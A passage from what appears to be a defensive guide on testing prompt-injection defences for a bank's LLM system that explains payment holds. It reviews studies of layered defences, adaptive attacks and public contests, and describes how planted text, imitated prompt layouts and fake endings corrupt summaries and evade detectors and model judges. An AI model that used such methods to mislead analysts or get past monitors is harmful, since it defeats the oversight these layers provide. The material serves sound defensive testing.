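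This explanation is plausible but incomplete. It describes the choice as binary, although the method lists three labels, and the structured prompt also let the model read the claim. Doubts that the model could express in free text may have disappeared when its answer had to fit a label. In any case, limiting the form of an answer does not enforce a verdict. The label was well formed, but the model that chose it had still read the attacker's text.

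Summaries fared worst because they require the model to make more decisions. It has to choose which evidence is important enough to include and how to express uncertainty, and planted text can influence each choice. The imitated layout was especially effective because the model often mistook the fake ending for a real part of the prompt. In the plain setting, this attack corrupted 96 per cent of the summaries without producing an explicit "benign" label in any of them, so a monitor that searched only for that label would have missed them all.

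The broader definition of success for summaries might also have raised the figures, since models omit things even when they are not attacked. But the disguised order had a success rate of zero in every setting, which suggests such omissions were rare here.

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst, a program that predicts success rates from earlier publications without calling a language model. It predicted that the direct order would succeed against the undefended classifier in 92 per cent of cases, but the order never succeeded against the real model. For the imitated layout and undefended summaries, it predicted 95 per cent, and the observed rate was 96. On average, its predictions were off by 30 percentage points for classification, 27 for summaries and 22 for recommendations. Their correlations with the real results were only 0.22, 0.42 and 0.47.

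An operator who multiplies published miss rates makes a similar prediction from old data, and the gpt-4o-mini figures are now old too. The main rates also have a margin of error of 7 to 9 points, and the attackers did not revise their texts.

### Layered defences for retrieval systems

Two studies tested layers in systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, used 847 fixed attacks on seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both from 2023. They added three layers in turn:

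| Defence | Attack success | Harmless texts flagged | Ordinary performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Filter on retrieved text | 41.0% | 8.2% | 97.1% |
| Filter and structured prompt | 23.4% | 6.4% | 95.8% |
| Filter, structured prompt and answer check | 8.7% | 5.7% | 94.3% |

The filter let through 56 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The structured prompt let through 57 per cent of those, and the answer check let through 37 per cent of the attacks that got past both. The table has no results for the structured prompt or the answer check alone, so it does not show whether the layers' misses were independent. The filter cut the success of basic attacks by 78 per cent, but that of sophisticated attacks by only 42 per cent.

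False alarms fell as layers were added, which Ramakrishnan and Balaji attribute to the answer check correcting an overcautious filter. However, a check that can overrule false alarms can also overrule correct ones. The paper also warrants caution because it still has a placeholder for its funder's name, and its reference list wrongly adds a third author to Perez and Ribeiro's 2022 paper.

In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) tested every combination of three layers of defense. The first screens the user's question. The second labels each part of the prompt by origin, ranks the parts and scans the retrieved documents for typical injections. The third checks the answer for signs of a successful attack. They ran 284 attacks and 224 harmless questions on GPT-4o and two small open models.

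The last column below is calculated from the single-layer results, assuming each layer lets through the same share of attacks regardless of the others.

| Layers | Attack success, measured | Attack success if independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | – |
| Question screening | 44.2% | – |
| Prompt labels and document scan | 51.8% | – |
| Answer check | 38.6% | – |
| Question screening and prompt labels | 31.5% | 32.1% |
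| Question screening and answer check | 26.7% | 23.9% |
| Prompt labels and answer check | 22.4% | 28.0% |
| All three | 11.3% | 17.3% |

The full combination did better than it would have if each layer missed attacks independently of the others. This can happen when layers cover different kinds of attack. Here, the question screening did not check the retrieved documents, which contained about a third of the attacks. Correlated misses are therefore a risk to measure, but they are not inevitable. The combined effect was still smaller than the sum of the individual effects, contrary to what Ahmed and colleagues claim. Separately, the layers lowered attack success by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 percentage points, a total of 79.6, while together they lowered it by 60.1.

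Answers to harmless questions stayed about as close to the reference answers as before, with a similarity score of 0.89 instead of 0.91. The layers wrongly blocked or altered 4.8 per cent of harmless questions. This is hard to reconcile with the 5.1 per cent for question screening alone, since adding layers should not remove its false alarms. The attack counts also differ, with 2,240 in the description of the sources and 2,840 in the final table.

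An explanation system would not get the full benefit of these layers. The bank's analyst has no reason to attack the tool, so screening the analyst's question does little, and 22.4 per cent of attacks succeed against the remaining combination. Even that figure mostly measures direct injection. Of the 32 attacks that passed all three layers, eight relied on hints in retrieved documents instead of explicit orders. Ahmed and colleagues tested attackers who did not know the defences and left an adaptive test to future work.

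### A zero that depends on tool calls

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) report the best combined result in *LivePI*, but for a different kind of system. They tested OpenClaw, an assistant that can read mail, run commands and use a cryptocurrency wallet, on a real server with test accounts. The 169 attacks arrived through email, group chats, documents, web pages and code repositories. The attacks succeeded in 10.7 per cent of cases with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29.6 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, with three other models in between.

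All the group-chat attacks succeeded on all five models. The software had assigned the user role to messages from anyone in the group, the same role it gave the owner's requests.

The defence had two layers. A filter looked for typical injection patterns before the model read the text, and a set of rules then allowed each tool call, blocked it, or sent it to a person. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate fell from 27.2 per cent to zero. In a separate test of ordinary work, the defence interrupted nine of 899 tool calls.

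Zhao and colleagues wrote seven of the rules specifically for the resources at risk in their test, and say that the result is not a general guarantee. They did not measure the layers separately, revise the attacks to get past the defence or run it on the other models. They also counted a call as stopped if it went to a person for approval, without testing whether the person would refuse it. In Yang's study, counting referrals to a human as caught lowered one judge's miss rate from 9.8 to 1.4 per cent.

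The zero result would not carry over to a model that only writes explanations, because it makes no tool calls for the rules to block. Only the pattern filter would still apply.

### Google's layers in use

Google runs layered defences in Workspace, its office software, where the Gemini model summarises emails and documents that outsiders may have written. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes a model trained on attacks, together with five further measures:

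- Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files and remove the affected content.
- Added instructions around the content remind the model to follow the user's task.
- Code refuses to display images from external addresses and removes suspicious links.
- The user has to confirm certain risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event.
- A notice informs the user when a defence has acted.

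Most of these defenses would also suit an explanation system, except for the confirmation of actions. According to Google's help page, Gemini may leave out the suspicious content or give no answer at all. At the bank, an account holder could plant such content so that the system gives no explanation, although the notice would at least tell the analyst why.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google updates these defences. Staff and outside researchers look for new attacks and record them in one catalogue, and a program generates variants. Google uses the attacks and variants to retrain its classifiers, refine the prompts of its model-based defences and train Gemini. It also measures each improvement by running simulated attacks with and without it.

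This process quickly updates every layer when a new attack is found. But because the layers rely on the same catalogue, an attack unlike anything in it could get past several of them, and a test built from that catalogue might not reveal the weakness. Neither Google post gives an attack success rate, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the layers provide together.

### Useful layers and false confidence

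Google argues that layers make attacks harder and more expensive, and push attackers towards methods that are easier to detect. Ahmed and colleagues consider layers necessary because attacks enter at different points. The example of correlated misses supports a more modest version of their case, since two additional layers still cut the share of successful attacks from 10 to 4.2 per cent. Alotaibi and Ahmed likewise accept that a layer with correlated misses is useful if it blocks anything the others let through.

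They object, as Yang does, to assuming that layers miss attacks independently without measuring whether they do. A bank that believes 0.1 per cent of attacks get through might stop reviewing explanations that it would have reviewed if it had believed the figure was 4.2 per cent. Yang also warns that even layers with nearly independent misses offer no assurance against an attacker who looks for a text that all of them miss. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks got past most of the defences they tested, so this concern is realistic.

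Nicolas Lidzborski, who works on the security of Gemini in Workspace, regards reactive filtering as a losing game of cat and mouse, according to *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google* (2026), a summary of his March talk. He still recommends layers, but wants them built into the structure of the system. *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google Speed* (2026) lists four layers: low-risk preparation of inputs, a hardened prompt, fixed control of each step by code, and cleaning of the output.

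The two positions are compatible if the operator distinguishes attack success rates from guarantees. The operator should measure the success rate on the assembled system, using the best attack for the task, instead of calculating it from separate tests. A guarantee doesn't depend on that rate. For example, if code prints the verdict, the printed word is right even when every detector has failed.

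### What holds whatever the text says

For each layer, the table separates what an attacker's wording cannot change from what the layer only makes less likely.

| Layer | Holds whatever the text says | Assumptions | Only less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitting an untrusted field | Its wording does not reach the model | The program finds every copy | The same claim arriving through a paraphrase |
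| Retrieval with the reader's permissions | Records the reader may not see stay out of the prompt | The permissions are correct | Nothing further |
| Normalising and escaping | The characters on the list are gone or harmless to ordinary code | The list is complete and the code correct | The model mistaking a sentence for a heading |
| Detectors | Nothing | – | Known kinds of injected instruction getting through |
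| Roles, marking and training | Nothing about the model's behaviour | – | The model obeying an injected instruction |
| Enforced verdict and figures | The printed values match the trusted source | The attacker can't alter the source, the code or the inputs to the verdict | Nothing about the surrounding prose |
| Typed values from a quarantined model | The writing model receives only permitted values from that field | No type allows free text, and no other path carries the text | A wrong value of a permitted type |
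| Voting across records | The chosen answer survives a set number of corrupt records | The limit on corrupt records is correct, and each writer has one vote | Damage beyond that number |
| Code checks against trusted fields | Every value that the code compares matches | The code links each value to the right field | Misleading wording around correct values |
| A second model as checker | Nothing | – | Unsupported statements getting through |
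| Plain-text display | The explanation loads no images and runs no code | The display program is correct | The analyst copying a harmful address |
| The analyst | Nothing | – | A false explanation leading to a wrong decision |

The layers' assumptions can also fail together. Omitting fields, using typed values and checking against trusted evidence all depend on the program knowing who wrote each piece of text, so mistakenly marking a single analyst note as trusted could defeat all three.

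## Testing the defences

A builder can confirm some of these assumptions, such as that no alert text reaches the prompt, by reading the code. Other layers only make an attack less likely, so the builder needs to measure how often attacks still succeed. Most published success rates come from fixed lists of attacks on assistants with tools, so a bank has to test its own system on its own kind of records.

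### Matched pairs of cases

Each test compares two explanations of the same closed case. The tester generates the first from the clean records, then plants text in one field and generates the second with the same model version, prompt and settings. Huang and Deng similarly ran each formula under every condition so that a harder formula would not be mistaken for a stronger attack.

Two controls make the comparison between the clean and injected versions of a case more reliable. A third version, which replaces the injection with harmless text of the same length, shows whether any extra text would have changed the explanation. The tester should also generate the clean explanation several times, because a model can leave out a fact in one run and include it in the next.

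The planted texts have to cover every field that outsiders can write, both kinds of text and every outcome in the threat model. The bank has three such fields: the transfer reference, an alert that quotes it, and an analyst's note with pasted text. Disclosure of another record drops out because the program retrieves only one account, which leaves six outcomes. With instructions and claims, that makes

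3 fields × 2 kinds of text × 6 outcomes = 36 combinations

Some combinations will not be feasible. Only 169 of Zhao and colleagues' 420 possible combinations of channel, technique and goal made sense.

The tester should report results for each field separately, because the overall success rate can differ widely from the rate for any one field. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 27.2 per cent of cases overall, but in 34 per cent through local documents, 20 per cent through email and none through public web posts.

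The set also needs harmless records that look suspicious. For the bank, these could include a reference asking the payee to disregard an earlier invoice, a security team note quoting a known injection, and an account that compliance really has cleared. The last is the most useful, because a defence that deletes every mention of a clearance would do well on the attacked cases but fail on this one.

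### Fixing the scoring rule first

The tester defines each outcome in writing before generating any explanations. Otherwise, a tester who knows which version produced a borderline text may be tempted to excuse it. These definitions also have to cover empty and unreadable answers. Huang and Deng put these in a separate category so that a model that returned nothing did not count as having resisted the attack.

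Many tests use a much simpler rule. According to *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), two common test sets, OpenPromptInject and AlpacaFarm, search the output for a planted phrase. That works when the attacker wants the model to print a certain word. For the bank, a search for "cleared" would give these results:

| What the attacked explanation does | Phrase search | Correct score |
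|---|---|---|
| States that compliance has cleared the account | Attack succeeded | Attack succeeded |
| Leaves out the three earlier alerts | Attack failed | Attack succeeded |
| Calls 14 transfers in 24 hours "somewhat busy" | Attack failed | Attack succeeded, if readers rate the risk lower |
| Reports that the reference claims a clearance and that the bank has none on record | Attack succeeded | Attack failed |

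The search is wrong in three of the four cases. An omission leaves no phrase to find, and softened wording can take any form.

The tester can catch the omission by checking the text against a list of required facts. To detect softened wording, the tester can use the blind risk ratings from the threat model, with three readers rating each text from 1 to 5. A text might count as softened if its median rating is at least one point lower than the clean version's. Huang and Deng concede that their score misses partial distortions of this kind because it records only whether the conclusion flipped.

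### Calculating the rates

Suppose the bank tests 400 closed cases, with and without an instruction planted in a payment reference. The attacker wants the explanation to omit the three alerts. Without the planted instruction, 360 explanations are fully correct, 25 omit the alerts and 15 contain some other error. With it, 45 of the 375 explanations that had mentioned the alerts now omit them, including 36 of the 360 that were fully correct. The bank also runs its detector on 500 harmless records that look suspicious, and the detector flags 15.

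| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Fully correct clean explanations / all clean explanations = 360/400 | 90% |
| Attack success rate | Alerts missing only after the attack / clean versions that mention them = 45/375 | 12% |
| Targeted success among correct cases | Fully correct cases that change to the attacker's goal / all fully correct cases = 36/360 | 10% |
| False-positive rate | Harmless records flagged / all harmless records tested = 15/500 | 3% |

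The two success rates differ because 9 of the 15 explanations with another error also lost the alerts. Sakib and colleagues follow the medical test set MedMisBench in using the targeted rate, which measures harm only to explanations that were sound before the attack. The broader rate also covers cases that were already difficult for the model, so the bank should report both.

The false-positive rate was measured on records chosen to be difficult. Ordinary records should produce fewer false alarms, so the bank needs a random sample of those records to estimate the daily workload.

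An attack's success rate means little without the model's results on the same cases with no planted text. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for biological designs, gives an extreme example. One model produced no usable verdict on the clean version of any of the six cases, so all six were left out of the flip rate calculation. The software returned zero for the empty list, and the results file therefore recorded a flip rate of zero for all three ways of planting text. The paper rightly reports that the rate was not measured.

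An attack's success rate without a defence matters just as much. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences on several models. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded in only 0.3 per cent of cases with no defence, so every defence appeared effective. Two detectors, PIGuard and the one from Protect AI, also kept attack success rates low on the weaker models, but they cut by a quarter to a half the share of ordinary tasks that the models completed.

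### How many cases are enough

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For 300 trials,

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1 per cent

If *n* trials produce no successful injection, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. A bank that sees no success in 300 trials therefore cannot exclude a rate of about 1 per cent, and showing a rate below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without a success.

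Small tests are also weak evidence of danger. Zhao and colleagues found that attacks through links to code repositories succeeded in all four cases on four of the models they tested. The same calculation in reverse gives a lower bound of 47 per cent for the true success rate. They call the result a warning of severe failures rather than an estimate of how common such failures are.

These formulas assume independent trials. If the bank rewords one injected sentence 300 times and the model resists the first version, it will probably resist most of the others for the same reason. Survey statisticians estimate the number of independent trials that a clustered sample is worth as

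*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of trials in each cluster and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. Here a cluster is one attack idea with all its rewordings. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials are worth:

| Composition of the 300 trials | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound if none succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 300 unrelated attacks | 300 | 1% |
| 10 attack ideas, 30 wordings each | About 19 | About 14% |
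| 1 attack idea, 300 wordings | About 2 | About 78% |

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the bank can't estimate it from a test in which every attack failed. But it can run the same attacks against the undefended system, where some succeed, and see how strongly the results depend on the idea behind each attack. This is only a rough guide, since a defence may change the correlation. Testing 50 different ideas is usually better than rewording one of them.

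The choice of cases can also distort a comparison. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time against several defences that fixed attacks rarely beat. The fixed attacks were tested on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones were tested on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, which may explain part of the gap.

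### Testing layers alone, removed and together

To find out what each layer contributes, the tester runs the same pairs through several versions of the system. With four layers, that means ten versions: one with no defence, four with a single layer, four with one layer removed, and one with the full stack. Testing every possible combination would take 16.

A defence can have a large effect when tested alone but a small one when removed from the full stack. Suppose the bank's detector cuts attack success from 40 to 15 per cent by itself, but removing it from the full stack raises the rate only from 3 to 3.5 per cent. Other layers already stop nearly everything it catches, so the small added protection may not justify its false alarms. The bank should still remove only one layer at a time and then test again. If two layers catch the same attacks, removing either one changes little, but removing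 both could greatly increase attack success.

Attack success is also the wrong measure for some components. In the medical defence by Sakib and colleagues, one step decides whether the judgments in a record need checking. Removing it made the system answer again 70 to 93 per cent more often and did not reduce attack success, so the step saves money without weakening the defence. Another step checks each judgment before deletion. Without this check, accuracy on the hardest questions with a true expert note fell from 52 to 40 per cent, because the system deleted good advice along with bad.

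Enforcement needs a different test, in which the tester replaces the writing model with a small program that returns the most harmful text the tester can devise, including a false verdict, a web address and a fake end to the explanation. The printed verdict and figures should still match the database, and the screen should load nothing from the address. The program stands in for a model that has already been successfully attacked, so the tester doesn't need to find an injected text that works.

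### Why fixed attack lists overstate safety

Testing a defence against a list of known attacks shows only how well it handles those attacks. Developers often train on the same attacks or similar ones, and an attacker can discard whatever fails and try something else. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority.

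Tests from 2026 found the same gap, though often a smaller one. The rows in this table come from different tests, so they do not rank the defences:

| Defence and test | Fixed attacks succeed | Adaptive attacks succeed | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, tool tasks | As low as 1% | Over 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Task repeated after the data, tool tasks | As low as 1% | Over 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
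| Meta-SecAlign, tool tasks | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard with GPT-4o-mini, tool tasks | 0% | 28.0% | Ma and colleagues |
| DataFilter with GPT-4o-mini, tool tasks | 12.6% | 33.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| Protect AI's detector with GPT-4o-mini, tool tasks | 7.2% | 15.4% | Ma and colleagues |

The strength of the attacker explains part of the difference. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power, and their attacks on detectors could also use the detector's confidence score. An account holder has no such knowledge, computing power or access to scores. Ma and colleagues assume someone who doesn't know which defence is running, learns only whether an attempt succeeded, and has six rounds to improve the text. PIGuard let through 71 per cent of attacks in the study by Nasr and colleagues, compared with 28.0 per cent with GPT-4o-mini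 and 4.6 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash in the study by Ma and colleagues.

A defence arguably needn't withstand unlimited effort to be useful to a bank. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they consider detectors a limited component that is still useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. Their stricter standard suits claims that a defence is robust, because knowledge of a widely used product spreads and attackers can copy a text that works. A bank should therefore test its defences against both a realistic attacker and one who has the design documents.

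Developers of newer defences have begun to run adaptive tests themselves. *SecOPD* (2026) tests its training method on text tasks with PISmith, an automatic attack that adapts to its target. PISmith succeeded in 97.9 per cent of cases against the undefended model, 94.0 per cent against Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence, and 9.0 per cent against SecOPD. However, these results come from the paper that introduces the method, and many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke also looked strong in their own papers.

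Ma and colleagues found that attacks worked better when the user let the retrieved content determine more of what the model should do. With PIGuard defending GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3 per cent of cases when the user had fully specified the action, and in 54.2 per cent when the content determined it. A request to explain a hold is similarly open-ended, because the model chooses which evidence to mention. The bank can narrow that choice by listing the facts that the explanation must cover.

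Defences that let ordinary code control the result worked better in these tests. Ma and colleagues' attacks had little success against systems that restrict tool calls by policy. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an attacker that kept revising its texts to extract secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in the application's code let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. Code can recognise a known secret much more easily than a misleading sentence, so this protection covers only the parts of an explanation that code can check by comparison.

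### When an adaptive attack fails

An attack may fail because the defence is strong or because the attack itself does not work. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another training method, ran PISmith against several models and defences. Against most of them, the attack never succeeded even once, so it had no success to improve from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and claims protection only against fixed attacks. A tester can check for a broken attack by running it on the undefended system first. If it fails there too, its failure against the defence is not evidence that the defence works.

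Testing a defence with only one method of searching for attacks is also not enough. *SpanGuard* (2026) reports that its defence, also called SpanGuard, let through 12.9 per cent of attacks under one search method and none under another. A competing defence, AttriGuard, let through 9.7 and 19.4 per cent respectively, so which defence did better depends on the method. The percentages would fit a test of only 31 cases, with four attacks succeeding against SpanGuard and three against AttriGuard under the first method, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

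People should also try to break the defences. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants together succeeded in every one, while the researchers' automatic search succeeded in 69 per cent. Nasr and colleagues also point out that failed attacks, however many, do not prove a defence sound.

For the bank, a workable adaptive test has five steps:

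1. The bank gives the testers the design, the prompt and the real length limits of each field.
2. It fixes a budget, for example 50 attempts for each of ten people, plus two automatic search methods.
3. One group sees every explanation. Another learns only whether an analyst would have lifted the hold, as an account holder might.
4. The testers also try to get their text labelled as trusted, for instance by having an analyst paste it into a note.
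5. The bank runs the best texts on new cases, because the testers have tuned them to the old ones.

The fourth step follows *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), a protocol that includes attacks on origin labels and on the people who approve actions. The protocol also specifies in advance what a good or bad result would mean, so a failure is harder to explain away.

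### LLMail-Inject, a public contest

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which attackers could adapt to the defences. Participants wrote an email to a simulated user whose assistant summarised recent messages or answered a question about them. An attack succeeded if the email reached the model, got past the defences and made the assistant send a specified message to a specified address. Participants knew which defences were running and learned which stages of their attack had worked, but they could not see the assistant's answer.

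Over two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 submissions. In the first phase, fewer than 1 per cent succeeded. A team might try hundreds of variants on one difficult level, which could lower this rate, so Abdelnabi and colleagues also report the share of teams that eventually solved a level they attempted.

The table gives that share for the level where the attacker had to steal a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The third column averages over all levels and includes only teams that eventually succeeded. For the last column, Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran the detectors on 25,323 submissions that had made the assistant call its email tool.

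| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Failed attempts before the first success | Recorded attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained text classifier | 60.0% | 89 | 60–68% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | – | – |
| TaskTracker, which looks for a change in a model's internal state | 44.0% | 159 | 76–95% |
| A language model as judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All defences together | 16.6% | – | 99.8%, without spotlighting |

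The judge caught 99.4 per cent of the recorded attacks, but nearly a third of the teams got past it. The figures differ because the first is an average over texts, many written against other defences, while the second measures what persistent people achieve against this one. A bank that knew only the first figure would badly underestimate the risk from a determined account holder.

Combining the defences helped a great deal in this contest. Disguising an attack also seems to weaken it, since the assistant called its email tool for about 19 per cent of the submissions that a detector flagged and only 4 per cent of those that escaped. Layers fail together when the attacks that pass the detectors are also more likely to work on the model, but here they were less likely to work.

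In the second phase, nobody defeated the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. Abdelnabi and colleagues had changed the classifier, the judge's prompt, the system instructions and several other parts at once, so they do not credit the result to any single change. With spotlighting, almost no attack on the other assistant, Phi-3, succeeded when the prompt was long, but they warn that this may be because the model could not process the marked text properly.

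Of the successful attacks replayed on models that had not been in the contest, 32 per cent worked on Meta-SecAlign-70B and 22.8 per cent on GPT-5, although both models had done far better on earlier tests with tools. The contest has a serious gap for explanation systems, because if a planted email had made the assistant write a false summary without sending anything, it would have counted as a failed attack.

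### Errors in the measurement

A language model often scores the explanations, because people can't read thousands of them. The text it scores may contain the attacker's words, which can mislead it too. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand for this reason. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-5.3 to judge attacks on several models, including GPT-5.3-Codex, and note that using a judge from the same family may bias the results. Where possible, they confirmed success from emails, transaction records and changed settings. An explanation leaves no such traces, so its score depends more on the judge.

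Even an honest judge makes errors that matter when attacks are rare. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of successful attacks and wrongly reports success in 5 per cent of the others. If it reports a success rate of 8 per cent, the estimated true rate is

(0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 3.5 per cent

Even with a perfect defence, the same judge would report 5 per cent. The bank measures these error rates by having people score a random sample of both kinds of result. It does this separately for each outcome, because a judge may detect missing alerts well but softened wording poorly.

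Two judges can report similar totals and still disagree about individual answers. Sakib and colleagues had a second model score 582 free-text medical answers. The two judges found 154 and 145 harmful answers without a defence, and 82 and 76 with it. However, they disagreed on 6 to 15 per cent of individual answers, depending on the set-up. The comparison between defences therefore looks sound, but a claim about any one answer would be unreliable.

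A simulated model cannot replace tests on the real one. The predictions of Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst were off by 22 to 30 percentage points on average. Results on old models also become outdated, because newer models may resist the texts in an old test set but not a new attack of the same strength. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a newer GPT model write 500 new texts using the techniques in their collection. With no revision after failures, 90 of the texts worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. The researchers treat these rates as a test of whether the techniques can be reused, not as the most an attacker could achieve.

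A low attack success rate on tool tasks doesn't carry over to written explanations, as GPT-5's results on text tasks showed. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defences, found more generally that defences which work on one test set often fail on others.

### Public test sets and what they lack

Two medical benchmarks come closest to this setting. MPIB, by Lee, Jang and Choi, places unsafe recommendations in retrieved documents and has a model rate the free-text answer for harm from 0 to 4. It suits explanations better because it scores prose. MedMisBench, by Zhou and colleagues, adds misleading context to multiple-choice questions, such as invented rules or statements attributed to an authority. It also supplies a truthful version of the context for each question, so a hospital can measure whether a defence discards accurate information. Neither uses full patient charts, which are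 longer and spread the evidence over many notes.

For other fields, a builder can borrow parts of existing tests and datasets. SEP tests whether a model follows instructions planted in text tasks, and LLMail-Inject offers thousands of attacks written by people, many of which read like ordinary work emails. AgentDojo's banking tasks have an assistant make payments, so they do not test how a model explains a hold.

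None of these sets covers the three kinds of case that this setting needs most outside medicine:

- In finance, alerts and suspicious-activity narratives with a fixed verdict, short fields that customers write, and a list of facts that the text must mention.
- In law, petitions and exhibits from opposing parties, where both sides make claims and a good summary attributes each claim to the party that made it.
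- In public administration, applications and grant proposals whose authors wrote almost all the evidence, with a published scoring rule.

An institution can build a test set from closed cases, replacing the real names and amounts with invented ones. It should keep part of the set private, because developers may train models or detectors on anything public.

### A release checklist

The limits below are suggested starting points for the bank. An operator should set its own limits based on how much harm a wrong explanation would do. If 250 of the bank's cases in a year contained a tailored attack, analysts would see two or three false explanations at a 1 per cent attack success rate and 70 at a 28 per cent rate.

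| Check | Enough for low-stakes reading | Enough for decisions with human review | No use if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and figures | The reader can open the trusted values | Code prints them, and they survive the test with a hostile writing model | The model can change a value that appears as the bank's own |
| Clean accuracy | At least 90% | At least 99% of released texts, with a template for the rest | Nobody has measured it |
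| Fixed attacks, by field and outcome | Upper bound below 5% | Upper bound below 1% for a reversed conclusion or invented reason | A writable field remains untested |
| Adaptive test | The bank has run it and knows the weaknesses | No reversed conclusion or invented reason within the budget | Testers reverse the conclusion repeatedly and readers cannot tell |
| Harmless records | The false-positive rate is known | Reviewers can handle the flags, and the text shows what is missing | Flags regularly remove required facts |
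| Readers | They know who wrote each quotation | With attacked texts, analysts decide as well as with the printed facts alone | They decide worse |

An example of low-stakes reading is getting an overview of an old case that requires no action. If the system meets the limits for reading but not for decisions, the bank can still give analysts the filled template.

The last row is the hardest to test and the most important for decisions. The bank gives one group of analysts the facts printed by code and another group the same facts plus an explanation written under attack, then compares how often each group lifts a justified hold. If the group with the explanation does so more often, the explanation should be left out of the review, even if its attack success rate is low.

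A result applies only to the version that the bank tested. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) shows how much a small change can matter. Attacks on the same Meta-SecAlign model succeeded in 32.0 per cent of cases when the planted text was in the user role and 20.4 per cent when it was in the role for untrusted input, while false positives rose from 0.2 to 3.6 per cent. These changes require a new test:

| Change | What to run again |
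|---|---|
| The writing model, including an update by its supplier | All pairs and the adaptive test |
| The prompt, message roles or markers | All pairs and the adaptive test |
| A new data source or field | The threat model, then all pairs and adaptive attacks for that field |
| A detector, its threshold or the checking model | Harmless records, the full stack, and the stack without that layer |
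| The analyst's screen | The display test and the comparison of analysts' decisions |
| A new published attack or an incident | The full stack against that attack and variants of it |

The bank should specify a fixed model version in its contract if the supplier allows it. If the supplier can change the model without notice, the bank can run a small set of pairs every day and switch to the template when the results shift.
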